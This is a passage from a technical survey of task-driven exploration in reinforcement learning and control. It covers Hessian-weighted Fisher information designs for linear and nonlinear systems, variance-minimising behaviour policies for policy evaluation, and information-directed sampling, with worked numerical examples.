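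Weighting Fisher information by the task can reverse which parameters are chosen for study. Yu and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the physical parameters of 26 robots and found that a few parameters can account for most of it. Their method, QOED, could drop a parameter with little information even if its Hessian weight were large enough to make it dominate the task-weighted criterion tr(H F⁻¹).

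### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a system has two parameters with Hessian weights of 100 and 1, and an agent has 100 episodes to study them. Each episode gives one unit of Fisher information about the parameter the agent chooses. With n₁ episodes on the first parameter and n₂ on the second, the expected excess cost is ½(100/n₁ + 1/n₂).

| Episodes on parameter with weight 100 | Episodes on parameter with weight 1 | Expected excess cost |
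|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.01 |
| 91 | 9 | 0.605 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 9 | 91 | 5.56 |

The best split is 10 to 1, or about 91 episodes to 9. One more episode on a parameter with weight h and n episodes so far lowers the excess cost by about ½h/n². At the best split this saving is equal for both parameters, so n is proportional to the square root of h. Dividing the episodes in proportion to the weights themselves (99 to 1) is hardly better than an even split, because it leaves the second parameter almost unknown. An agent that has the weights the wrong way round (last row) has more than five times the excess cost of one that ignores the task.

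With d parameters that the agent learns separately in this way, the best split gives an excess cost of (√h₁ + … + √h_d)²/(2N), while an even split gives d(h₁ + … + h_d)/(2N). The square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares, so the even split's excess cost is at most d times the best split's. The ratio approaches d when only one parameter matters, and it is 1 when all the weights are equal. With one weight of 100 and nine weights of 1, it is about 3.

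The limit of d on the gain depends on the assumption that every episode is equally informative about whichever parameter the agent chooses. In real systems, some parameters are much harder to study than others, and some exploration policies give almost no information about the parameter that matters, so the gain can be much larger than d.

### Linear systems

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson worked out the theory for systems in which the next state is Ax + Bu plus Gaussian noise, where x is the state, u is the input, and the agent must learn the matrices A and B. The agent observes the state for T steps, with a limit on the average energy of its inputs, and then makes a decision. The main case is the linear quadratic regulator, where the goal is to keep the state near zero without using large inputs, and the best controller has the form u = Kx.

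They assume that the system is stable, so that its state doesn't grow without limit when left alone, and that the cost and the best decision change smoothly with the parameters. The smoothness assumption excludes choices from a short list, such as a soft strike or a hard one, where an error in the friction estimate has no effect until it is large enough to change which strike is best. The knowledge gradient is more suitable for these choices.

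The best exploration depends on the unknown A and B, both through the Hessian and through the Fisher information. Their algorithm, TOPLE, deals with this by alternating between learning and planning:

1. The agent applies random noise for a short period and estimates A and B by least squares.
2. It computes the Hessian as if the estimate were correct and finds the inputs with the smallest tr(H F⁻¹).
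3. It applies those inputs for twice as long, estimates A and B again, and goes back to step 2.
4. At the end, it chooses the controller that is best for its latest estimate.

In step 2, the agent considers only periodic inputs, which repeat after a fixed number of steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that a near-optimal periodic input always exists and that gradient descent can find it efficiently.

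They also proved that, for long enough experiments, the excess cost of TOPLE's controller is at most a constant times

σ² log(d/δ) × Φ/T

with probability 1 − δ. Here σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of state variables, and Φ is the smallest trace that any policy within the energy limit can achieve. A matching lower bound, σ²Φ/(64T), holds for every exploration policy within the limit and every way of turning the data into a decision. Up to the constant and the logarithm, then, no other method can do better, even one that reacts to the data at every step.

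The lower bound applies to the worst system in a small neighbourhood of the true one. It would be false for the true system alone, because an agent that ignored its data and happened to guess the right controller would have no excess cost. A separate result shows that certainty equivalence makes nearly the best possible use of any reasonable dataset, so a better method of designing the controller cannot make up for badly chosen data.

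They compared TOPLE with three other exploration methods: maximising the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, minimising the trace of its inverse, and using random Gaussian noise whose covariance is the best possible for the task. They constructed two systems with d state variables to bring out the differences.

In one of these systems, all d state variables behave alike, but errors in one of them are penalized much more heavily. Both methods that ignore the task have a larger excess cost than TOPLE, by a factor that grows as d² for random noise and as d for the other method. With ten state variables, these factors are about 100 and 10, apart from constants.

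In the other system, one variable has a long memory and the rest have none. A small input has a lasting effect on the first variable, so methods that aim for uniform accuracy use most of their energy on the others. But disturbances also build up in the first variable, which accounts for most of the cost. As its memory gets longer, all three alternatives become worse than TOPLE by a factor that grows without limit. The bound of d doesn't apply because the same input energy gives different amounts of information about different parameters.

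Simulations with 60,000 steps reproduced both patterns. TOPLE also did best on a more typical system, with randomly generated input effects and costs. The comparison favoured the alternatives, because Wagenmaker and colleagues computed the alternatives' inputs from the true A and B, while TOPLE had to learn both.

An agent that tries to perform well while it learns collects poor data for the final decision. As it improves, its inputs settle into a fixed relation u = Kx, and it can no longer separate the effect of the input from the effect of the state. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that if the agent's total regret during learning is at most R, its final excess cost is at least of order 1/R. The lowest achievable regret over T steps grows as √T, so an agent that achieves it has an excess cost that falls no faster than 1/√T, while TOPLE's falls as 1/T. After 10,000 steps, these rates give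 0.01 and 0.0001, apart from constants.

### A goal that random noise rarely reaches

In a linear system, random inputs eventually reveal every parameter, so better exploration saves data but isn't essential. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023) show in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* that random inputs can fail almost completely when the system is nonlinear. Their example has a single state variable x, which changes according to

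x′ = 0.8x + u − 3(b₁(x) + … + b₁₀(x)) + noise,

bᵢ(x) = max(1 − 100(x − cᵢ)², 0).

Each b is a narrow bump that has an effect only when x is within 0.1 of its centre cᵢ. The agent knows the shapes and positions of the bumps but none of the 12 coefficients. Its task is to keep x at c₁ = 10, the centre of the first bump, which requires an input of 5. An agent that didn't know about the bump would apply an input of 2, and its next state would be around 7.

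Only the first bump matters for this task, since a good controller keeps the state away from the other nine. The three exploration methods did very differently:

- **Random noise** almost never reaches the goal. If the state starts at 0 and one ignores the other bumps, noise with the maximum permitted energy brings x within 0.1 of the goal about once in 60 episodes of ten steps.
- **Uniform estimation**, based on work by Mania and colleagues, plans its route and does reach the bumps. But it tries to learn all 12 coefficients equally well, so it spends most of its effort on bumps that the controller will never meet.
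- **Task-driven exploration**, which minimises tr(H F⁻¹), goes to the first bump often enough to learn its coefficient.

Over 100 trials, only task-driven exploration learned a good controller, and it came close to the optimum.

The method applies to systems of the form x′ = Aφ(x, u) + noise, where φ is a known list of features, such as the bumps, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. The features must be bounded, and some mixture of the permitted exploration policies must give information about all of them. Wagenmaker and colleagues also assume that the features vary smoothly with the input, that the controllers vary smoothly with their parameters, and that there is a single best controller.

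As in TOPLE, the agent alternates between estimating A, computing the Hessian and exploring for longer. Finding an exploration policy is harder than in the linear case, because the agent doesn't know which states it can reach or how. A routine called DynamicOED turns this search into a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. Suppose there is one state variable and the agent has so far collected the information Λ, the sum of φφᵀ over its data. A little more data with features φ would lower tr(HΛ⁻¹) at a rate of

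φᵀ Λ⁻¹ H Λ⁻¹ φ.

The agent uses this quantity as a reward, learns a policy that earns a high reward, adds the new data to Λ, and recalculates the reward. The reward is large only for features that are both poorly known and important for the task. In the example with 100 episodes, the reward for each parameter is h/n². At the even split, the reward is 0.04 for the parameter with weight 100 and 0.0004 for the other, so the agent studies the more important parameter until the two rewards are equal at about 0.012.

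Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the excess cost after T episodes is at most σ²/T times the smallest achievable trace, plus a term that shrinks faster, as 1/T^1.5. The lower bound has the same form with a factor of 1/3, but requires some extra conditions. The faster-shrinking term can have a very large coefficient, so the guarantee is not very informative for short experiments. The theoretical version of the algorithm relies on an optimisation step that may be infeasible in practice. In the experiments, the agent instead sampled a plausible system from its beliefs, tried many random action sequences in it, took the first action of the best sequence, and then replanned.

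### Results on a drone and a car

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles, with 50 steps per episode. One was a drone, simplified to three positions, three velocities and constant gravity. Every method started with 10 random episodes. Averaged over 200 trials, task-driven exploration reached an excess cost of 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while random noise and uniform estimation both took more than 40.

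The drone's equations are linear apart from the constant for gravity, so random noise reveals all the parameters. Weighting the parameters by how much they matter for the task, and choosing inputs to match, produced the gain of about a factor of two.

In the drone experiment, one agent explored by trying to do the task as well as possible. It did much worse than task-driven exploration, and with enough episodes it also fell behind random noise and uniform estimation. As with the low-regret methods, doing a task well can produce data that is poor for learning it.

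The car moved in two dimensions, and its acceleration depended on the direction it faced. To make the problem harder, Wagenmaker and colleagues gave the agent more features than the true equations needed. Each method started with 100 random episodes. Averaged over 100 trials, task-driven exploration again needed roughly half as much data as the other methods.

Of the three experiments, only the drone experiment used the Hessian as derived above. On the car, the agent found its controller by random search, so the controller was never exactly optimal and the cost still had a slope G with respect to the parameters. Computing the full Hessian also took too much memory. Wagenmaker and colleagues replaced H with GGᵀ, which gives weight to parameters whose errors have a large immediate effect on the cost. They did the same in the ten-bump example. The replacement worked well in practice, though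 they acknowledge that their theory doesn't justify it, since G would be zero at an exact optimum.

### Models with nonlinear parameters

Many physical models don't have the form Aφ(x, u). The length of a pendulum, for example, appears in its equations as both a multiplier and a divisor. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to such models in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, using the same Fisher information as ASID.

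The ALCOI algorithm has two stages. The agent first uses part of its budget to run an initial policy and make a rough estimate of the parameters. It then computes H and F at that estimate, finds the policy with the smallest trace, and collects most of its data with that policy, still running the initial policy in some episodes as a safeguard. It then refits the model and chooses the best controller for the new estimate.

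Another difficulty with nonlinear models is that two very different sets of parameters may predict the same data, as with the rod whose centre of mass could be on either side of the middle. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that any set of parameters that predicts the initial policy's data almost perfectly is close to the true one. This condition, named after the mathematician Łojasiewicz, fails if the initial policy never touches the object.

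The Hessian may also need a correction. A parameter that doesn't affect the best controller has a Hessian weight of zero, so a policy that minimises the trace has no reason to collect any information about it. F may then have no inverse, and the formula for the estimation error breaks down. The rough estimate could also give a weight of zero to a parameter that does matter. ALCOI avoids both problems by adding a small number ν to every diagonal entry of H, and minimises

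tr((H + νI) F⁻¹),

where I is the identity matrix.

In the example with 100 episodes, suppose the weights are 100 and 0 instead of 100 and 1. The best design uses every episode on the first parameter, and the excess cost is 0.50. With ν = 1, the agent uses about 9 episodes on the second parameter, and the excess cost rises to 0.55. This 10% increase protects the agent if the second weight is really 1, because the design without ν gives no information about the second parameter, however many episodes it uses.

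Lee and colleagues proved that, given enough episodes, ALCOI's excess cost is with high probability at most a constant times the smallest regularised trace divided by the number of episodes. A smaller ν improves the final rate but requires more episodes before the guarantee applies. If every parameter matters for control, ν can be zero. For models that are linear in the parameters, the guarantee matches the 2023 lower bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor. There was no lower bound for other models, but Lee and colleagues conjectured that the same match holds.

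One test of ALCOI used a system like the one with ten bumps, but in two dimensions. Four hills at equal distances from the origin push the state away, and the agent has to bring the state to a point beside one of them. The hills' positions are the unknown parameters. Over 100 runs, ALCOI had a lower excess cost than random noise and A-optimal exploration at every stage. Random noise failed to reach the hills, while A-optimal exploration divided its visits among all four.

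In a second task, the agent had to swing a pole upright by moving a cart, without knowing six quantities such as the masses and the friction. ALCOI again did better on average than random exploration over 900 runs. In both tests the agent used a convenient standard type of controller instead of solving for the best one, so the results don't follow exactly from the theory.

### When even good exploration needs a lot of data

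All these results assume the agent observes the full state, but often its sensors report only part of the state, with noise. Lee and Tsiamis's group studied this case for linear systems with quadratic costs in the 2026 work on LQG control. The agent collects N trajectories with some exploration policy and then designs a controller by any method.

Their lower bound has the same form as before. Among systems very close to the true one, there is always one for which the expected excess cost is at least

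tr(H F⁻¹) / (4N).

This bound is half of what certainty equivalence achieves when data are plentiful, so no method of designing the controller can do much better. The bound applies only beyond a certain number of trajectories. With less data, a fixed, cautious controller that ignores the data may be better.

Because the bound depends only on H and F, it shows which systems are hard to learn. Control theorists have long known that in some systems a tiny modelling error ruins the controller. Lee and colleagues calculated H and F for several of these systems.

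One example is a variant of a classic problem by the control theorist John Doyle, in which a single number σ sets both the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. The unknown parameter is the strength of the input. As σ shrinks, the cost of the best controller and the Fisher information under a fixed exploration policy both approach constants, but the Hessian grows as 2048/σ^1.5. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the agent needs 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. Less sensor noise and a smaller penalty on effort make the problem harder to learn because the best controller becomes so aggressive that the system is barely stable. If the agent could see the full state, the Hessian would grow only as 9/√σ, and the same drop in σ would require 10 times as much data.

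The designer can make this controller more cautious by treating the sensor as noisier than it is. The controller then needs less data, but it performs somewhat worse once the agent has plenty.

In another example, the cost is highly sensitive to the unknown parameter, but each step gives little information about it. The sensor reports x₁ + s·x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are the two state variables, and the parameter describes how x₁ evolves. For large s, the best possible cost approaches 28, the Hessian is about 86s, and the Fisher information per step falls as 1/s². The agent explores with the best controller and adds random noise to its inputs. The table shows the number of steps needed for an excess cost of 1 when s = 100, calculated from these values with the trace formula.

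| Standard deviation of added noise | Fisher information per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6/s² | 2.3 million |
| 1 | 20.4/s² | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 194/s² | 220,000 |
| 100 | 17,600/s² | 2,400 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of the sensor noise, makes almost no difference. Noise 100 times stronger helps greatly, but few real motors could produce or tolerate it. At every noise level, making s ten times larger multiplies the required data by 1,000. Lee and colleagues tested only the best controller with added random noise, so specially designed inputs might do better, though limits on input energy would still restrict how much information the agent could obtain.

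Changing the hardware may then be more effective than changing the exploration. In a similar system, Lee and colleagues let the sensor's designer choose s. Over the range they studied, a larger s lowered both the cost of the best controller and its sensitivity to errors, but made the unknown parameter harder to learn. They looked for the s that minimised the sum of the best cost and the expected excess cost. This value rose with the amount of data, so an agent with few trajectories is better off with a smaller s, which makes learning easier. The calculation depends on the unknown parameter, so they suggest planning for its worst plausible value.

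Some exploration policies give no useful information however long the agent runs them. Lee and colleagues describe a system in which changing the parameter alters the effects of the state and the input by amounts that cancel out under a controller close to the best one. An agent that explores with that controller sees the same behaviour whatever the parameter is. The Fisher information is zero while the Hessian is positive, so the excess cost never falls. Adding some random noise to the inputs solves this.

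More data cannot correct a model with the wrong equations. In the variant of Doyle's example, suppose the agent assumes a value for one part of the system, the value is off by ε, and the agent learns the rest perfectly. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²H. It doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks.

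## Which states should be sampled to estimate the value of a given policy?

Policy evaluation is the task of estimating the unknown value of a fixed policy. For example, an advertiser with a new rule for placing adverts, or a carmaker with new driving software, wants to know how well it will perform before relying on it. The policy being evaluated is called the target policy, and the policy that collects the data is called the behaviour policy. The knowledge gradient is of no use here because it assigns value only to observations that might change a decision, whereas the aim is to estimate the target policy's value.

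The obvious method, called on-policy evaluation, is to run the target policy many times and average the returns. It gives the right answer on average, but it can take a lot of data. In *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) mention a data-centre cooling simulator that needs 10 seconds per step, so a test of a million steps would take about 116 days.

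### Following the policy can waste samples

Suppose there is one decision, and the target policy takes action L with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.9. Rewards from L have a standard deviation of 10 and rewards from R a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries each action a fixed number of times, averages the rewards for each, and weights the two averages by 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate is unbiased however the agent divides its samples, as long as it tries both actions. Its variance is

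0.1² × 10²/n_L + 0.9² × 1²/n_R = 1/n_L + 0.81/n_R.

| How the agent divides 100 samples | L | R | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the target policy would | 10 | 90 | 0.109 |
| Equally | 50 | 50 | 0.0362 |
| Optimally | 53 | 47 | 0.0361 |
| To learn both averages equally well | 99 | 1 | 0.820 |

Following the policy gives three times the lowest possible variance, because it collects only ten rewards from the noisy action. The optimal number of samples for an action is proportional to π × σ, its probability under the target policy times the standard deviation of its reward. This rule follows from the task-weighted trace criterion, with weights set by the target policy. In the last row, the agent ignores the target policy and samples in proportion to σ², so it takes nearly all its samples from an action that the policy rarely chooses.

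Equal sampling is almost optimal here only because L's high noise nearly offsets its low probability, so π × σ is 1 for L and 0.9 for R. If R is the noisy action instead, π × σ is 0.1 for L and 9 for R. The optimal variance is then 0.83, compared with 0.90 from following the policy and 1.62 from equal sampling.

Sampling A actions equally never gives more than A times the optimal variance, as with an even split between parameters, but following the policy has no such limit. If L has a probability of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 100, and R still has a standard deviation of 1, following the policy gives a variance of 1.01, which is 25 times the optimum.

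Fixing the proportions of L and R also reduces the variance. If the agent instead draws its actions at random from the target policy and takes an unweighted average of the rewards, the number of times it draws L varies by chance. When the mean rewards of L and R differ by 10, this raises the variance from 0.109 to 0.199.

### Uncertainty in later states

With several steps, an action also determines which states the agent can learn about next. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2022), in *ReVar*, derived the optimal proportions for problems shaped like a tree, where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. They define a quantity B(s) for each state, starting from the last step and working backwards:

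B(s) = Σ π(a|s) √(σ²(s, a) + γ² Σ P(s′|s, a) B(s′)²).

The outer sum runs over actions, the inner sum runs over possible next states, and P is the probability of reaching each next state. After the last step, B is zero. The optimal proportion of samples for each action is its term's share of the outer sum. If the agent visits a state n times and samples optimally from there on, the variance of the estimate of that state's value is about B²/n.

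Under this formula, uncertainty in later states affects earlier choices. Suppose L and R now earn no reward themselves, but L leads to a state with B = 10 and R to one with B = 1. With γ = 1, the agent should still choose L 53% of the time, as if the noise were in the first reward.

In an example by Mukherjee and colleagues, the target policy chooses evenly between two actions at every state. Action 1 has a reward variance of 400 and leads to a state where both rewards have variance 400. Action 2 has a reward variance of 600 and leads to a state where both have variance 4. An agent that considered only the first reward would sample the actions in proportion to the square roots of 400 and 600, taking action 2 about 55% of the time. Including the second step changes these values to 800 and 604, so the agent should take action 1 about 54% of the time.

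### When the variances are unknown

These proportions require the agent to know the variances in advance. ReVar, the practical algorithm, estimates them as the data come in:

1. The agent estimates the standard deviation of each reward and adds a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Without the margin, an action that happened to give two similar rewards would look noiseless, and the agent might neglect it.
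2. It estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state has followed each action.
3. It computes the proportions backwards from the last step.
4. In each state, it takes the action whose count is furthest below its proportion. If L should have 53% of samples and has 5 so far, while R should have 47% and has 6, the agent takes L.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ReVar with an oracle that is given the variances. The oracle's squared error after n samples falls as 1/n, provided every state keeps receiving a fixed share of the samples. They proved that ReVar's excess error over the oracle falls as 1/n^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, so the excess becomes negligible relative to the oracle's error as n grows. In the L and R example, following the policy instead gives a variance three times the optimum, however many samples are collected. The proof for ReVar covers only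 trees with known, deterministic transitions, and the bound is loose if the optimal plan rarely takes some action.

One experiment used a tree of 15 states. In each state, the target policy took an action with reward variance 0.01 95% of the time and one with variance 20 the other 5%. ReVar had lower error than on-policy sampling and eventually matched the oracle. A method that considered only the immediate reward did poorly. The experiment did not test uniform random exploration, which would probably have done well. With γ = 1, the variance formula gives 4.5 times the oracle's variance for on-policy sampling, but only 1.6 times for choosing both actions equally often.

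The other experiment used a 4×4 grid, which is not a tree because the agent can reach most squares by several routes. ReVar again had a lower error than on-policy sampling. It also had a lower error than the oracle, which is possible because the oracle's proportions are optimal only for trees.

### Sampling under a safety limit

The most informative actions may be harmful. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) therefore assumes that a safe default policy exists, such as the advertising system already in use. Every episode has a safety score, and higher is better. After any number of episodes, the total expected score must be at least (1 − α) times what the default would have achieved.

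Suppose the default policy scores 10 per episode and α is 0.2. The required average is 8, so each default episode adds 2 points to a safety budget, and an episode that scores zero uses 8. The agent can therefore run one zero-scoring episode for every four default ones. The limit applies to the running total rather than to each episode, so it may suit applications where failures lose advertising revenue, but not those where they cause car crashes.

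SaVeR tracks this budget using cautious estimates of the safety scores. When the budget is negative, the agent runs the default policy. Otherwise it explores in the early episodes (the first 100 out of 10,000, for example) to learn the safety scores, then uses ReVar's proportions.

In some problems, a safety limit prevents the agent from matching the best unconstrained sampling plan. Mukherjee and colleagues construct such a problem with three actions, whose safety scores are 0.5 (the default), 0.5 + α and 0, and whose reward variances are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.25. Suppose the target policy takes all three equally often and α is 0.1. The best unconstrained plan would give 89% of the samples to the third action, which is unsafe, but the safety limit allows at most 25%. The variance of the value estimate then stays more than three times the unconstrained optimum, however many samples the agent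 collects.

For trees without this problem, they proved that SaVeR's excess error also falls as 1/n^1.5, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The upper bound on SaVeR's excess error is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it measures the excess over an upper limit on the safe oracle's error rather than over the error itself.

The experiments covered an 11-action bandit, a 30-action bandit built from film ratings, the 15-state tree and the 4×4 grid. SaVeR had a lower error than a safe form of on-policy sampling in all four. It also had a lower error than SEPEC, an earlier method for safe evaluation, in the two bandits. All the methods stayed within the limit, but the others took the safe action more often than necessary.

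### Problems that are not trees

A tree with two actions per state has 15 states after four steps and about a million after 20. Most real problems have fewer states because different routes lead to the same state, but the backward calculation doesn't work when routes meet. Data from one route then also helps to evaluate the other, so the best proportions at earlier and later steps depend on each other. Mukherjee and colleagues found no closed formula for this case. On grids, ReVar and SaVeR use the tree formula as an approximation.

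Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a different estimator, which treats each episode separately and corrects for the behaviour policy by importance sampling. If the agent takes L half the time instead of 10% of the time, returns that follow L are multiplied by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and returns that follow R by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The method also subtracts a baseline, an estimate of Q(s, a), from each return and adds back the baseline's average under the target policy. This removes the variance caused by the random choice of action, such as the extra 0.09 in the one-step example.

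For any problem with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, Liu and colleagues proved that the best behaviour policy takes each action with probability proportional to π√u, where u is the variance that remains after the action. In practice, the agent learns u and the baseline from logged data before it collects new data. The table shows how much data each method needed to reach the same accuracy, relative to a plain on-policy average. All three methods learned from the same logs.

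| Problem | On-policy with baseline | Better sampling, no baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Simulated ant | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Hopper | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Walker | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Much of the gain comes from processing the same data better. Once the baseline is in place, better sampling saves a further 23–49%. These figures don't count the logged data, and Liu and colleagues recommend on-policy evaluation when the logs are very small.

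According to *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025), Liu and Zhang's (2024) method without a baseline chooses the best action probabilities for the current step as if the agent would follow the target policy afterwards. This avoids estimating the transition probabilities, which the fully optimal version would require.

A behaviour policy designed in a simulator may do badly in the real system. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* by searching for the changes in transition probabilities that would most increase the variance of each method's estimates. The variance rose more for two earlier variance-reducing methods than for on-policy sampling. It rose least for Chen and colleagues' own method, which trains the behaviour policy against the worst change the search can find.

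They also compared the methods under one shared set of altered transitions, and their method had a lower variance than on-policy sampling. However, they chose the alterations that were worst for on-policy sampling, which favours the other methods. The tests were small, consisting of random problems with 30 states and 15 actions, and a stock-ordering task.

### Many value functions at once

An agent may need several predictions from the same experience. A general value function is the expected discounted total of any signal under a given policy, such as how often a robot will bump into a wall. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, describe GVFExplorer, which learns one behaviour policy for all of them. It takes each action in proportion to

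√(Σ πᵢ(a|s)² Mᵢ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the value functions and Mᵢ is the variance of the return for the i-th one. With one value function and one step, this is π × σ again.

Suppose one target policy takes L 10% of the time and another takes it 90% of the time, with standard deviations of 10 for L and 1 for R as before. The formula gives L 91% of the samples. After 100 samples, the variances of the two estimates add up to 0.99, compared with 1.66 if the agent alternates between the two policies and so samples L and R equally often.

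The agent learns Mᵢ by bootstrapping, as it does values. The variance at one step is the squared temporal-difference error plus the discounted variance at the next step. The variances change with the behaviour policy, so the agent keeps updating both. Jain and colleagues proved for small tabular problems that no update raises the total variance, although their derivation omits the update's effect on the variance of later steps.

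The table gives the mean squared error from tests of the method on 20×20 grids, after 2 million steps (4 million for the grid divided into rooms).

| Task | Uniform random | Alternating between target policies | Mixture of target policies | GVFExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, same signal | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| Two policies, different signals | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Four rooms, one signal drifting over time | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
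| 40 value functions | 2.66 | 2.35 | 2.64 | 1.66 |

GVFExplorer's error was 1.6 to 13.5 times lower than that of uniform random exploration. Two older directed methods did worse than uniform random exploration in every test that included them, so directing exploration does not guarantee lower error. With neural networks in a continuous version of the grid, GVFExplorer had an error of 5.2 after a million steps, against 16.8 for alternating between the policies. It also reduced errors faster than uniform and alternating exploration on two simulated robots, though with only five runs each.

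When the target policies already headed towards the important states, alternating between them reached a similar error to GVFExplorer with less data. Uniform random exploration also did better than GVFExplorer when Jain and colleagues merged each group of four neighbouring squares into one, because the variance estimates had become inaccurate.

Sharing data across policies works best when the policies are similar. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives similarity conditions under which the number of samples needed does not grow with the number of policies. Practitioners can check these conditions on logged data before collecting more.

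GVFExplorer's formula sets the proportions in each state but ignores how hard it is to reach that state. Russo and Pacchiano (2025) account for this difficulty in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*. They assume that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, the reverse of the assumption in ReVar's proof. A state's importance then depends on its value deviation, the largest gap between the value of a possible next state and the average value of the next state. If all possible next states have the same value, errors in the estimated transition probabilities don't affect the value estimate. The amount of data a state requires grows with the square of this deviation, and the hardest combination of policy and reward determines the total.

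Russo and Pacchiano's algorithm, MR-NaS, estimates the transition probabilities and computes the best achievable distribution of visits. It mixes in some random actions and stops once every value estimate is within a chosen error ε with a chosen probability. As the required probability approaches 1, the number of samples stays within a factor of four of a limit they calculate. That limit may be well above the true minimum, and they don't determine the size of the gap.

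MR-NaS was tested on four kinds of small problem, including a river of up to 30 states in which the agent must swim against the current, and was accurate on all four. GVFExplorer's results were mixed, and it tended to do worse where an agent acting at random would seldom reach the rewards. MR-NaS must solve an optimisation problem over every state and action each time it updates its plan, and both its guarantee and these experiments are limited to problems whose states and actions can be listed in a table.

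## What changes when information is weighed against the reward it costs?

The sampling plans for policy evaluation ignore differences in how much reward each sample gives up. These differences matter when an agent keeps the reward it earns while learning, because some actions provide information with much less lost reward than others. The online knowledge gradient (KG) adds the value of one more observation to each action's estimated reward. Information-directed sampling (IDS) divides the reward given up by the information gained. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) sets out the method for bandits, following a shorter conference version in 2014.

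### The information ratio

From its belief, the agent calculates two numbers for each action a:

- Δ(a), the expected regret: the expected reward of the best action, whichever that turns out to be, minus the expected reward of a.
- g(a), the information gain about the best action: the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's belief about which action is best.

If π is a list of probabilities for the actions, Δ(π) and g(π) are the averages of these numbers. The information ratio is

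Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

At each step the agent finds the π with the lowest ratio, draws an action from it, and updates its belief.

The information must be about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer always picks their favourite of the products shown, so the best policy is to show everything. An agent with a bonus for information about all the customer's preferences could hide the favourite to learn the second choice, then hide both to learn the third. An agent that follows IDS always shows everything, because it already knows that this is the best action.

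### Why the best choice can be random

Suppose the agent knows that action 1 succeeds half the time. Action 2 succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate is 75%. Each success is worth 1. The expected regret is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for action 1 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for action 2. Trying action 1 gives no information, while trying action 2 once gives 0.123 bits. The ratio of regret to information depends on how often the agent tries action 2.

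| Probability of trying action 2 | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.34 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.24 |
| 2/3 | 0.15 | 0.082 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.33 |

The ratio is lowest when the agent tries action 2 with probability 1/3. If action 2 fails, the probability of the better case falls to 7.7%, and the agent tries action 2 again with probability 1/11. If it succeeds, the probability of the better case rises to 43%, and the agent is certain to try action 2 again.

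If a deterministic rule depends only on the belief, its expected regret here grows in proportion to the number of steps for at least one starting belief. If the rule selects action 1 for some belief, the agent learns nothing, so it keeps the same belief and selects action 1 forever, even if action 2 is better. If the rule selects action 2 for every belief, the agent never stops taking it, even if it is worse.

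To minimize the ratio, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions. In a graph of information against regret, the actions used by an optimal mixture all lie on one straight line. Mixing the two actions at the ends of that line in the right proportion gives the same average regret and information, so the agent can find an optimal mixture by checking every pair.

### A limit on regret

Russo and Van Roy proved that for any policy the expected regret over T steps is at most

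√(Ψ̄ × H × T),

where Ψ̄ is the average information ratio and H is the entropy of the initial belief about which action is best. The proof has three main steps.

1. The information gain at each step is the expected drop in entropy. Entropy starts at H and cannot fall below zero, so all the expected gains together add up to at most H.
2. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret at step t is √(Ψₜgₜ).
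3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of these square roots to √(ΣΨₜ) × √(Σgₜ). The first sum is Ψ̄T and the second is at most H.

Computing a number from the bound requires a limit on the ratio. If rewards vary by at most 1 and entropy is measured in nats, the ratio under IDS never exceeds half the number of actions. If rewards are a linear function of d unknown parameters, it never exceeds d/2, however many actions there are. If every action reveals the same information, it never exceeds 1/2.

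For ten unrelated actions, each equally likely to be best, H is ln 10 = 2.30, and the regret over 1,000 steps is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000) = 107. For 1,000 actions whose rewards depend on five parameters, the bound is 131. If the 1,000 actions were unrelated, the bound would be 1,858, which is more than the agent could lose in 1,000 steps.

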